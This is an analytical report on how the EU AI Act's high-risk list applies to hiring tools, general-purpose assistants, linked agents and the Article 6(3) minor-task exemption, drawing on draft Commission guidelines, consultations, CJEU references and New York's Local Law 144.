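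Whether the present entry covers a system depends on whom the system is used for. One objection is that this ignores the effect on customers, since a false alarm can lead to someone losing a bank account whoever runs the software. That objection supports adding a use to the list, but it doesn't change what the present entry covers.

The essential-services area has an entry that might apply to the same software. It covers scoring a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A bank cannot safely rely on the exception, because money laundering is not the same as fraud. It usually does not need to, because looking for suspicious payments does not assess whether a customer will repay a loan. But if the bank feeds the suspicion score into its lending model, the combined system evaluates creditworthiness, and the bank has to explain why the exception should apply.

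### What respondents wanted from the list

The consultations drew opposing complaints. The 2025 questionnaire asked respondents for practical examples of systems in each listed use, points they found unclear, and views on whether the list needed amending. The Commission promised to publish a summary based on aggregated data without quoting respondents directly, which makes it difficult to trace an example in the draft to whoever asked for it.

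According to CADE, CDT Europe argued in its response to the 2026 draft that the Commission had read several entries too narrowly, including those on biometric categorisation and migration. In education, it wanted the list to cover systems that assess pupils during a course, not just those that mark final exams. The case for this is fairly good, because the entry covers the evaluation of learning outcomes, including where schools use the results to steer a pupil's learning, which happens mostly during a course. The objection is that every app that marks a spelling exercise would then need a conformity assessment.

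CDT Europe also wanted systems that administer tax credits to count as deciding access to essential public assistance. A tax credit reduces a person's tax bill or pays them money, and for a low-income family it may serve the same purpose as a welfare payment. Whether it is "assistance" depends on whether one classifies it by its legal form or its effect. The same disagreement arises in the Commission's lending examples.

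CDT Europe also objected that some of the Commission's examples wrongly implied that human oversight could take a system out of the high-risk category, despite the Commission's general statement that human involvement does not change the classification. It urged the Commission to pay more attention to automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions.

In their recorded complaints, businesses mostly asked for more time, and their lawyers warned them about the broad reading of the product route. Both sides could be right, since the Commission may have read the product rules too broadly and some Annex III entries too narrowly.

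### Two cases from Sofia

Bulgarian courts were the first to bring the AI Act before the CJEU. The Sofia District Court has referred two cases that cite the Act, and both show how many conditions must be met before the high-risk rules help anyone.

In Case C-806/24, the telephone company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was automated decision-making under Article 86 of the Act. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system.

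*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists the 17 questions the court asked in November 2024. Seven cite the AI Act. One is whether a judge can demand the source code and the "black box data" behind an invoice. Another is whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must take part when a company uses automated decisions in consumer contracts. Many of the rest concern ordinary consumer law, such as whether the company can base its compensation for early termination on the standard monthly fee when the customer signed up at a promotional rate.

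None of the 17 questions is about whether the billing software is an AI system or appears on the high-risk list. It is probably not an AI system, because a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff follows rules that people wrote, and it is probably not on the list, because Annex III does not mention telephone bills. The customer may well deserve an explanation of his bill, but he is more likely to get one under consumer law.

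Case C-245/25 concerns the list more directly. A Sofia court will decide a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, on the basis of an expert's report. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), the expert used software that simulates a road accident from data he enters. The software's makers had not intended it for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own knowledge. The court first asks whether such software is high-risk under point 8 of Annex III, which covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law.

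EU Law Radar thinks that, read literally, the high-risk list does not cover the expert's software, because an expert is not a judicial authority and the software did arithmetic rather than legal interpretation. But it adds that the Act's stated concerns about bias, error and opacity are the same whoever runs the software, if the result ends up in the same judgment.

The words "on its behalf" weaken the literal reading more than this suggests. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude lawyers' tools from the entry because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. Unlike a lawyer, a court-appointed expert works for the court and establishes facts that the judge cannot. The entry covers facts as well as law, so it does not matter much that the software interprets no statutes.

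Intended purpose is a bigger obstacle, because the law looks at the provider's intention, and a company that sold accident software for use outside the EU may never have considered its use in a European court. But if the software was made for insurers' engineers and the expert turned it into a tool for courts, he might have taken on the provider's duties himself. The program may also not be an AI system at all if it only applies equations of motion that people wrote into it.

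The CJEU may not decide any of this, because the rules in question did not apply when the Sofia court asked. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, and it depends on a high-risk classification that now takes effect only in December 2027. In its last two questions in the insurers' case, the Sofia court asks whether a court can seek an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply, and whether the Act covers older legal relationships that still have effects. If the answer is yes, national courts could bring new EU laws into disputes years early, as EU Law Radar points out. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026), the consultant Adam Leon Smith concluded that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet.

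The CJEU has already rejected a request from the same Sofia court for a different reason. The court sent a second set of questions in the Yettel dispute in July 2025, and the CJEU ruled them manifestly inadmissible that December. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the request did not give enough information about why an answer was needed or how EU law related to the national rules. The order covered only the second request. Smith still treated the first as pending in May 2026, and EU Law Radar lists the insurers' case as pending too. Neither has produced a ruling on what the high-risk list covers.

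### When the list applies and how it can change

The Commission published its draft guidelines 15 weeks late. A week before the deadline, the Commission official Renate Nikolay had signalled a possible delay, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A spokesperson said the Commission wanted to take in as much feedback as possible. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the delay was a key reason the amendment postponing the rules moved faster.

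The Commission extended the consultation on the draft by a month from its original closing date of 23 June 2026. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It had not announced their adoption by early December. Companies classifying a system now have to work from a draft whose examples may change and which still quotes the definition of "safety component" from before the amendment. Even so, Secure Privacy advises a company that departs from the draft to keep its reasons on file, because authorities will start from the Commission's reading.

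The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have applied. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the duties for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later. Businesses had lobbied for a two-year delay, so they got part of what they wanted. Most of the technical standards were still missing in October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service counted one published standard, on quality management.

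Systems already on the market get further relief through an exception that, Cooley explains, applies by type and model. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling others of the same model without the new duties, as long as the design stays materially the same. This gives vendors a reason to launch in November 2027 and then change as little as possible. It also creates another scope dispute, about how much retraining counts as a significant change in design.

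The Commission must review the list every year and can change it by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider factors such as how widely people use the systems, what harm they have done, whether those affected can opt out, how reversible the results are, and whether a human can override the system. Human review can therefore help keep a whole type of system off the list, but it does not exempt an individual product whose use is already listed.

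Removing a use is harder, because the removal must not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

### The hiring tool on the list

Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those for analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The tool that scores 400 applicants does all of these. If it learned its scoring from past hires, it is an AI system with a listed purpose and is therefore high-risk, even though a recruiter chooses among the top 50.

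The vendor could try selling the tool as two products, one that extracts qualifications from each CV and one that ranks the results. That should fail, because the Commission assesses connected modules together. According to Cuatrecasas, its draft also treats analysis and filtering as a continuum where they may restrict someone's access to a job.

A charity that uses the tool to rank volunteers has a better argument that the entry does not cover its use. The entry refers to selecting "natural persons", which includes volunteers, but it appears under the heading of employment, and volunteering is usually not employment.

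The crude version, which adds points from a typed-in table, is not an AI system, so the list does not apply to it. A version between the two is the most open to dispute. Suppose the vendor fits a logistic regression to the records of past hires, and it gives ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience, just as the typed table does. Each of the 400 applicants gets the same score from both products. The regression may well be outside the Act under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, but it is inside on CDT Europe's view.

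The vendor might even copy the weights into a table by hand and claim that the product infers nothing. This argument is weaker, because the Act's preamble counts deriving a model from data as part of inference. But the vendor's best argument is still that the product falls outside the definition of AI, because the tool profiles people and so doesn't qualify for the exemption for minor tasks.

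## General-purpose assistants and the EU high-risk list

A list of high-risk uses is written as if each product had a particular use. Software that ranks job applicants has one, but a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot can screen CVs for a recruiter, grade essays for a teacher, draft a judgment for a court or plan a holiday. The AI Act calls such a product a general-purpose AI system, meaning that it is built on a general-purpose AI model and can serve many purposes.

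According to the European Parliament's research service, the companies that develop the underlying models have separate duties that depend on what the models can do. Those duties do not replace the high-risk rules. Dantas argues in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that providers obscure this point and that the separate duties are "not a free pass". An assistant can still be high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use.

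### Who decides what an assistant is for

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as shown by the provider's documents and statements. How customers use the system is not part of the definition. If a company sells an assistant for summarising meetings and schools use it to mark essays, marking remains outside the intended purpose, however many schools do it.

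If the company could have predicted that teachers would use the assistant for marking, Article 3(13) classes that use as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", even though the teachers have done nothing wrong. The provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse. But misuse cannot make a system high-risk, because it is by definition outside the intended purpose, as the European Commission points out in its draft guidelines.

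The provider therefore writes the description that determines its own duties. A vendor could sell a CV ranker as a "document assistant" and hope to avoid a conformity assessment. The submission by Homo Digitalis shows that the Commission knew about this difficulty by mid-2025, when the Commission asked in a consultation how intended purpose applies to general-purpose systems.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper suggests instead that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the task. This matches how people work with assistants, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. The user's intention counts only if the user has become a provider.

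### The presumption in paragraph 12

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers providers that market a system as "broadly applicable" to many kinds of task and setting, without restricting it or ruling out high-risk uses consistently in all their documents. The Commission will deem the system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. It would check the contracts, terms of service and usage policy as well as the marketing and technical documents. A disclaimer in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or positioning promote the disclaimed uses.

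The effect is easiest to see with three versions of one assistant that share the same model and features.

The provider of the first version advertises help with "any task at work" and excludes no uses. This assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12, although the provider never mentioned hiring. Read literally, the paragraph would require the provider to prepare it for listed uses in all eight areas, from marking exams to assessing visa applicants, which a company seems unlikely to do for one chatbot.

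The second version has the same advertising, but its terms of service prohibit recruitment and other high-risk uses. If the website also shows HR managers how to compare candidates, the prohibition has no effect. DLA Piper notes that many providers mention recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing. If a provider never mentions these fields and displays the prohibition prominently, but keeps the slogan about any task, it is unclear whether the slogan promotes using the assistant for hiring. In *EU AI Act Part 6*, the software company Airia called the Commission's approach "sound in principle" but asked for more worked examples of borderline cases like this.

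The provider of the third version sells it for drafting emails and summarising meetings. Every document names the excluded uses, and none of the sample prompts involves judging a person. This version is not high-risk, even though it can rank CVs as well as the first version can. Paragraph 12 does not require the provider to block the excluded uses or check whether customers respect the limits.

The Commission adds that the presumption applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), reads this as a further condition, although "in particular" normally introduces an example. The difference hardly matters for a chat assistant, because people will foreseeably use it to screen CVs. It could matter for a transcription app advertised "for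 every conversation". Because the app cannot rank people, the presumption would not apply on Jones Day's reading, but it might on the literal one.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1)(c) contains the most important way, for assistants, that a customer can take on the provider's duties. It applies when someone changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk.

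Suppose the employer with 400 applicants gives up its dedicated hiring tool, uploads the applications to a chat assistant and asks for the best 50. If it uses the third version, it has turned a writing aid into a recruitment system and becomes the provider. It must then complete a conformity assessment and prepare technical documentation for software whose training it cannot inspect. If it uses the first version, the assistant was already high-risk and its deemed purpose included recruitment. The employer has changed nothing, so it remains a deployer, with much lighter duties.

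Customers are therefore better off when their supplier advertises broadly than when it carefully excludes high-risk uses. Article 25(2) makes an exclusion worse for them. The original provider must normally give the new provider information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, said in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* that the most advanced adopters already consider the acceptable use policy when they negotiate licences. Savova could imagine providers competing on how limited or general their intended uses are, as well as on performance.

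It is unclear how much a customer must do to change a system's purpose. An employer that builds a workflow and runs it for every vacancy has plainly made a hiring system. A manager who pastes three CVs into the assistant on one occasion has used it for the same purpose, but it would be odd to require them to have a quality management system.

Both industry and civil society asked the Commission to clarify this. ACT, an association of small software developers, asked in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) for examples of the boundary and for assurance that ordinary configuration or fine-tuning would not unexpectedly transfer the provider's duties. According to CADE, CDT Europe noted that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider did not intend it, and wanted the guidelines to specify when deployers take on the provider's duties.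 The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Does the presumption go beyond the Act?

Business groups warned that the draft could bring general-purpose AI into the high-risk category, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. BSA, which represents business software companies, argued in its response to *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". Its September publication, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), added that the Commission was turning a test of purpose into a test of capability, because no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use.

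This overstates what paragraph 12 requires. A provider has to write consistent documents, and the third version stays off the list although it can do everything the first can. BSA also wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, but the presumption is in the sentence before, so the deletion would leave it in place. If Jones Day is right that foreseeability is a condition, the deletion would make the presumption broader.

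The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued more convincingly in its July 2026 statement that paragraph 12 makes intended purpose hard to distinguish from foreseeable misuse. If a provider's ability to foresee a use is evidence that the provider intended it, few foreseeable uses would still count as misuse.

The text and history of the Act also favour the objectors. Article 25(1)(c) refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so the legislature evidently expected some to start outside the high-risk category. In its 2022 negotiating position, the Council of the EU proposed high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, unless the provider excluded all such uses in good faith. The final Act omits this rule, and paragraph 12 would bring back something close to it through non-binding guidance.

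Others reply that the list would otherwise be easy to avoid. A vendor of hiring software could rename it a general work assistant, remove the word "candidate" from its brochure and let customers write the ranking instructions. Article 25 would then put the duties on the customers, so the authorities would have to find thousands of employers instead of one vendor, and few of those employers could test the software properly.

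Paragraph 12 contains two rules, and the one about disclaimers is much easier to defend. Article 3(12) already counts sales materials as evidence of purpose. A company that advertises its product for comparing candidates intends it for that use, regardless of its terms of service, and a court would probably agree.

The rule about silence is weaker. Smith (2026) summarises it in the title of *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. The ordinary meaning of "any task" includes hiring, which helps the Commission. But the statutory definition refers to the "specific context and conditions of use", and a slogan about any task specifies neither. A provider that challenged the rule would have a good chance of winning.

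The rule could still be useful, mainly by changing how providers advertise. A provider can avoid it by excluding high-risk uses everywhere, but then it has to tell recruiters, courts and public authorities not to use the product for those tasks, and it loses sales. Providers that want those customers would have to accept the duties.

BSA proposed an easier exemption, under which a system would not count as high-risk if the provider clearly presents it as general-purpose and "not specifically developed/designed" for high-risk uses. Almost any assistant fits that description, including one whose provider is happy for recruiters to use it. ACT made the more modest request that a narrow product with clear and consistent limits should not become high-risk just because the underlying model can do more. The Commission could grant ACT's request without changing paragraph 12, which already depends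 on how the provider presents the system.

### Linked systems and AI agents

Many assistants now work as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can pass work to one another. Suppose an employer connects four agents, of which only the third clearly evaluates applicants. The first collects applications from an inbox, the second extracts qualifications, the third scores the applicants, and the fourth books interviews with the people the recruiter picks.

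The European Commission's rule against splitting a product into modules (paragraph 75 of the draft) covers these agents if their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". The extraction agent is part of the high-risk system because the scores depend on what it extracts. The booking agent probably is not, since it runs only after the recruiter has chosen.

Paragraph 76 contains two exceptions for parts that are "genuinely separable". A procedural or preparatory part can still use the minor-task exemption if it does not structure or supply outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A part falls outside the high-risk category altogether if someone puts it into service independently and it contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. The inbox agent might qualify for the first exception if it only files applications, but not if it also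 discards those it classifies as spam, because it is then rejecting applicants.

Lawyers and businesses mostly accepted the reason for the rule. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, called it "a particularly helpful signal" given the spread of agents. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry agreed that preventing circumvention is legitimate, but it found "material influence" too vague for companies that combine agents from different vendors with open-source parts. It also feared that if the whole setup profiles people, every agent in it could become high-risk. The draft partly clarifies "material influence" for recruitment tools. DLA Piper reports that the indicators include whether a tool produces an output about each individual and whether it contributes to the substance of a decision.

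BSA objected that the maker of a harmless component could face high-risk duties because another company built the component into a hiring tool. Paragraph 75 gives little support for this fear, since it classifies the combined system, and the company that assembled that system would naturally be responsible for it. Paragraph 90 gives more support, because in it the European Commission denies the exemption to a component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems" without repeating that the system must influence a decision. Paragraph 90 looks hastily drafted, since it refers readers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons.

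Even so, a component needs an exemption only if its own intended purpose is on the list, which the provider assesses before selling it. A document sorter sold for invoices does not become high-risk just because a buyer uses it on CVs. A sorter advertised for any workflow could be high-risk, because paragraph 12 could give it a high-risk purpose and paragraph 90 could then remove the exemption.

The rule is hardest to apply when nobody designs the combination. An employer might tell a general assistant to fill a vacancy, and the assistant might collect applications, score them and send rejections without being told to take those steps. The Commission's rule covers components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which implies that somebody configured them. Here the employer wrote one sentence, and the provider may have excluded recruitment in all its documentation. In that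 case, the employer is the provider of a high-risk system if the sentence changed the assistant's intended purpose. If it did not, the system is not high-risk and nobody has the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even though the assistant has rejected applicants.

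## The EU exemption for minor tasks

A system whose purpose is on the high-risk list can still avoid the high-risk duties if it does only a minor part of the work. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, the provider can exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions, unless the system profiles people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies before any authority looks at the product. Critics objected most to this self-assessment when the EU negotiated the exemption in 2023.

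### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exemption for minor tasks. Any system intended for a listed use was high-risk, however small its part in the decision. The Council and the Parliament both wanted an exemption but proposed different versions, which a Council of the EU negotiating document from September 2023 sets side by side.

The Council would have exempted a system whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision, such as a translation that an official reads for information. The Parliament wanted a listed system to be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, in as little as one page, and the authority would have had three months to object. The provider could have started selling at once, but would have risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

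In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), Amnesty International and 117 other civil society organisations rejected both versions, blamed industry lobbying for the change and demanded the Commission's original wording. They objected that a company subject to the law could decide "unilaterally" whether the law applied to it. They expected uncertainty about which systems were high-risk, different interpretations in different countries, too few staff at the authorities to check companies' assessments, and an advantage for unscrupulous developers. "Unilaterally" described the Council's version more accurately than the Parliament's, under which an authority would have received every claim.

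Later that month the Council's presidency offered a compromise. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, and three fixed conditions would replace both general tests. Providers would have to document their reasoning and register the system, authorities could check it afterwards, and a system that profiled people could never be exempt. The Parliament's negotiators wanted conditions that gave providers more freedom. The Council of the EU recorded that talks on 2 and 3 October ended without agreement on the issue.

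The Parliament's legal service then criticised the exemptions, but the leading members of the Parliament kept them in a revised form, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. In reply to a request for access, published as Schmalenberger's *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023), the Parliament said that its legal service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal paper dated 13 October.

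The negotiators agreed on the wording of Article 6 later that month, as Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported. The final Act has four conditions instead of three, and it drops the September compromise's requirement that a procedural task be "of low complexity".

The campaigners lost, although the result met some of their concerns. A provider can judge more confidently whether its system fits one of four described tasks than whether it poses a "significant risk". But the final version lacks the Parliament's notification procedure, so an authority that disagrees with a provider has to discover the problem itself.

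### The four conditions

A provider needs to satisfy only one of the conditions. The European Commission explains each condition in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which are not yet final.

The first condition covers narrow procedural tasks. The Act's preamble gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates. The Commission adds software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. Such software rearranges information without evaluating it. Software that scores or ranks the material, or labels some of it "useful" and the rest "less useful", evaluates it and so fails the condition.

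The Commission thinks software that spots incomplete forms and returns them to applicants could also qualify. This example is generous, because if the software wrongly returns a visa form the day before a deadline, the applicant may lose the chance to apply.

A provider can also claim the exemption for software that improves the result of an activity a person has already completed, for instance by making the text of a decision clearer. The Commission points out that the legislature wrote "improve" and not "review". The software must not produce a materially different result or change anyone's rights or economic position.

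Yet the Commission also accepts software that flags errors in finished work, which is hard to reconcile with that limit. A benefits officer might forget to count one child when calculating a family's payment. If the software flags the mistake and the officer corrects it, the family's economic position changes. If the officer may not correct it, flagging it is pointless. The provider can argue that the officer made the change, but the provider of almost any advisory tool could make the same argument.

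The third condition covers software that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The preamble's example is a tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. This condition gives software a larger role than the others, because a person may use the comparison to replace the original assessment. The Commission therefore adds three limits:

- The human assessment must be complete before the software examines it.
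- The software may compare a decision with earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new outcome.
- A person must properly review any discrepancy, taking into account what the first assessor considered. The software has to provide information about the discrepancy, since a bare warning would not allow such a review.

A benefits office could thus use a tool that reports that an officer refused one application although the office granted similar ones, but the tool could not recommend granting it. The provider of the tool that detected the missing child might have a stronger case under this condition, if the tool works by comparing decisions, because the condition allows the outcome to change after proper review.

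The last condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files. A narrow procedural task can take place at any stage, but a preparatory one must come before the assessment. The Commission considers how close the task is to the final decision and whether the output is general information or an evaluation of the particular case. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines can qualify, but software that recommends a result in the case cannot.

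The Commission would exempt the legal-reference tool because it does not analyse the concrete case. This is true if the officer searches for "housing benefit" and gets a list of provisions. But if the software reads the applicant's file to work out which provisions are relevant, it has analysed the case, and it may leave out a provision that would have helped the applicant.

### How narrowly to read them

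Article 6(3) opens with a general statement that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The four conditions follow. The European Commission treats them as exhaustive, not as examples, and sees no room for a separate assessment of risk. On its reading, a provider cannot claim the exemption by arguing that its system is harmless for some other reason.

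The exemption's limits can leave a harmless system classified as high-risk. A water company might add an AI alarm to a pipe that already has two conventional alarms, which would still work if the AI failed. If the AI alarm counts as a safety component of the water supply, its provider probably cannot claim the exemption, because monitoring water pressure is not paperwork and does not prepare or improve anybody's assessment.

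The history of the Act supports the Commission's position. The Parliament's version would have let providers argue about risk in general, but the negotiators replaced that version with fixed conditions. It is also easier for an authority to check what a tool does than to predict what harm it will cause.

In principle this reading also protects providers, because a system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains. But the Commission partly weakens that protection by wanting the conditions read in light of the opening statement, so that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. An authority could accept that a tool's task is procedural and still deny the exemption because the output affected who got a visa, which is close to the separate assessment the Commission ruled out.

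The Commission also interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights. EU courts commonly treat exceptions this way, so the approach will be hard to challenge in general. Providers can still argue that the exemption is meant to ensure case-specific proportionality, as the Commission itself says, and that it cannot do so if almost no system qualifies.

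The Commission does not exempt a system just because a human checks its output, though this is a vendor's most natural argument. It also matters whether the person works before or after the software. If a teacher marks essays and software then looks for marks that are out of line with earlier ones, the software could qualify, because a person has already finished the assessment. Software that marks the essays itself could not, even if a teacher approves the marks.

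The first school's vendor has to classify its software before selling it, when it does not know how carefully its customers' teachers will read. It therefore cannot rely on the argument that a teacher who rereads every essay makes the software just as safe, though that may be true of some teachers.

### Systems that profile people

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. In its 2022 position, the Council wrote only that profiling "should not typically" count as accessory. The September 2023 compromise changed this to "always", which removed the need to argue about how much a particular profile mattered.

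The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. Since AI systems are automated by nature, the European Commission has providers ask only whether the system uses personal data and whether its makers intend it to evaluate personal aspects of a person. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those traits to predict how they will behave is. Customs software that estimates whether a shipment breaks import rules evaluates goods, so it does not profile anyone, even though it uses information about the traders.

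Because of this override, the exemption makes little difference in lending. The high-risk list covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating a person's economic situation. A system that evaluates creditworthiness is therefore almost certainly profiling. Software that only copies figures from a bank statement into a table does not profile the borrower, but it arguably does not evaluate creditworthiness either, in which case it is not on the high-risk list and needs no exemption.

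Slightly more tools can qualify for the exemption in education. Admissions software can sort applications by grade without evaluating any child, as in the Commission's example. Software that marks pupils' work, predicts which level of course would suit them or monitors them for cheating probably evaluates their performance or behaviour. In hiring, the list covers analysing and filtering applications as well as evaluating candidates, so a vendor can still claim the exemption for a tool that organises files, but not for one that estimates how good an applicant is.

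A recruitment tool can lose the exemption for profiling people even if it evaluates no applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool compares recruitment decisions with earlier patterns to detect inconsistencies and departures from company policy. The tool could meet the condition on decision patterns, but it loses the exemption because it also profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

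The example follows the statute, which refers to profiling "natural persons" without requiring that the decision affect them. The result is still awkward, because such a tool could protect applicants from a biased recruiter, and the high-risk duties make it more expensive to sell. A vendor could try to keep the exemption by comparing decisions by department instead of by individual. That would not help much in a department with one recruiter, because all the department's decisions would be that recruiter's.

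The same reasoning casts doubt on the preamble's example of the teacher. A tool that finds inconsistencies in one teacher's grading seems to evaluate that teacher's performance at work, which is profiling. The Commission avoids the problem in its example about benefits offices by specifying that the tool does not evaluate staff. A provider of a grading tool could specify the same and report only the unusual grades. But if the report goes to a head teacher who knows who marked which class, it will serve as an evaluation whatever the provider intended. The CJEU may have to decide whether the rule on profiling makes the preamble's example of an exempt system high-risk.

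### One tool in five versions

An employer could buy any of five versions of software for handling applicants' files. Each version is a separate product that does only the task listed for it in the table.

| What the tool does | Likely result | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicate files | Exempt | It also removes files that are merely similar |
| Sorts files by vacancy | Exempt | It chooses the vacancy that suits each applicant |
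| Extracts fields such as degrees and dates | Exempt | It judges which experience is relevant |
| Labels files "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | Already high-risk |
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | Already high-risk |

The exemption covers extracting fields but not labelling files. The first three versions resemble the preamble's examples of procedural tasks and leave the recruiter to form an opinion. The fourth version's label is itself a value judgement relevant to the decision, which the Commission excludes from procedural tasks. Nor is the fourth version preparatory, because it evaluates the particular file. If "useful" means that the applicant looks promising, the tool also profiles people.

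The vendor of the fourth version could argue that its labels describe documents, not people. That argument would work if the software labeled pages "less useful" only when they were too blurred to read, which is close to flagging an incomplete form, but not if it gave a cover letter that label for being unconvincing.

The fifth version cannot qualify for the exemption, however it is described, because ranking applicants means evaluating them. The hiring tool that scores 400 applicants fails for the same reason, even if its scores only help the recruiter prepare to read the applications.

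An extraction tool can do as much harm as a tool that assigns labels, since an applicant may lose an interview if the tool misses their degree. The exemption therefore depends on the type of task and only roughly matches the harm. A possible defense is that a recruiter can check an extracted degree against the CV but has nothing to check the label "useful" against. The exemption also depends on how the extracted fields are used. If the vendor connects the third version to the fifth, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system.

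### How the exemption is policed

A provider makes a record before selling an exempt system. The European Commission expects this record to describe the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the high-risk list, which condition for exemption it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. The exemption frees deployers from their high-risk duties, so an employer that buys an exempt tool depends on the vendor's judgement that the tool is exempt. The Commission encourages buyers to look the system up in the EU database, where the provider must register it.

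Self-assessment treats companies equally only if different providers would classify the same tool the same way. There is little evidence on whether they would. In an early attempt to classify AI systems used in business functions, 40% of the classifications remained unclear, but that figure covers the Act's risk classes in general and doesn't measure how often people would disagree. Measuring consistency would require having many people classify the same product descriptions separately and counting how often their answers matched. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the exemption. According to CADE, CDT Europe has warned that several examples in the Commission's draft could lead to inconsistent application.

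The EU nearly abolished registration for exempt systems, which the Commission proposed in 2025 as part of the digital omnibus, the package that later postponed the high-risk rules. The case for abolition is that providers have assessed these systems as not high-risk, so it seems odd to enter them in a database built for high-risk systems. An authority that wants the reasoning can ask the provider for it.

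But an authority can only ask about a system it knows exists. The Council of the EU gave traceability and oversight as the reasons for registration in 2023, and the Commission's own 2026 draft says registration is meant to keep exempt systems traceable. Registration also takes little work. Under the 2023 compromise, a provider had to enter its contact details, the product's name and purpose, the condition it relied on and a short summary of its grounds. Abolishing registration would have saved providers little work and made wrong claims to the exemption much harder to find.

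The Council and the Parliament both restored the registration requirement, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The Council adopted the final text, which keeps the requirement with some changes, on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

Once the rules for listed uses apply, an authority can use the database to choose which systems to check. Under Article 80, it must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider wrongly classified it as exempt. If it finds that the system is high-risk and in use beyond its own country, it informs the Commission and the other member states, and the provider must correct the system throughout the EU. This partly answers the campaigners' fear that each country would apply the exemption differently. Their worry about resources remains, because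 authorities do not have to search for wrongly classified systems.

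## Hiring software in New York City and in American courts

The EU's high-risk list covers recruitment software whether or not a person makes the final choice, while New York City's law covers a hiring tool only if its output carries enough weight in the decision. Employers judge that weight themselves, usually without telling anyone. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, so there is some evidence of how this self-assessment works. Rejected applicants have also sued two software companies under federal statutes that Congress wrote long before employers used AI, and in those cases judges decide what the law covers.

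### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) applies to automated employment decision tools, which use "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law covers such a tool only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. It does not cover a tool that sets pay or chooses whom to dismiss.

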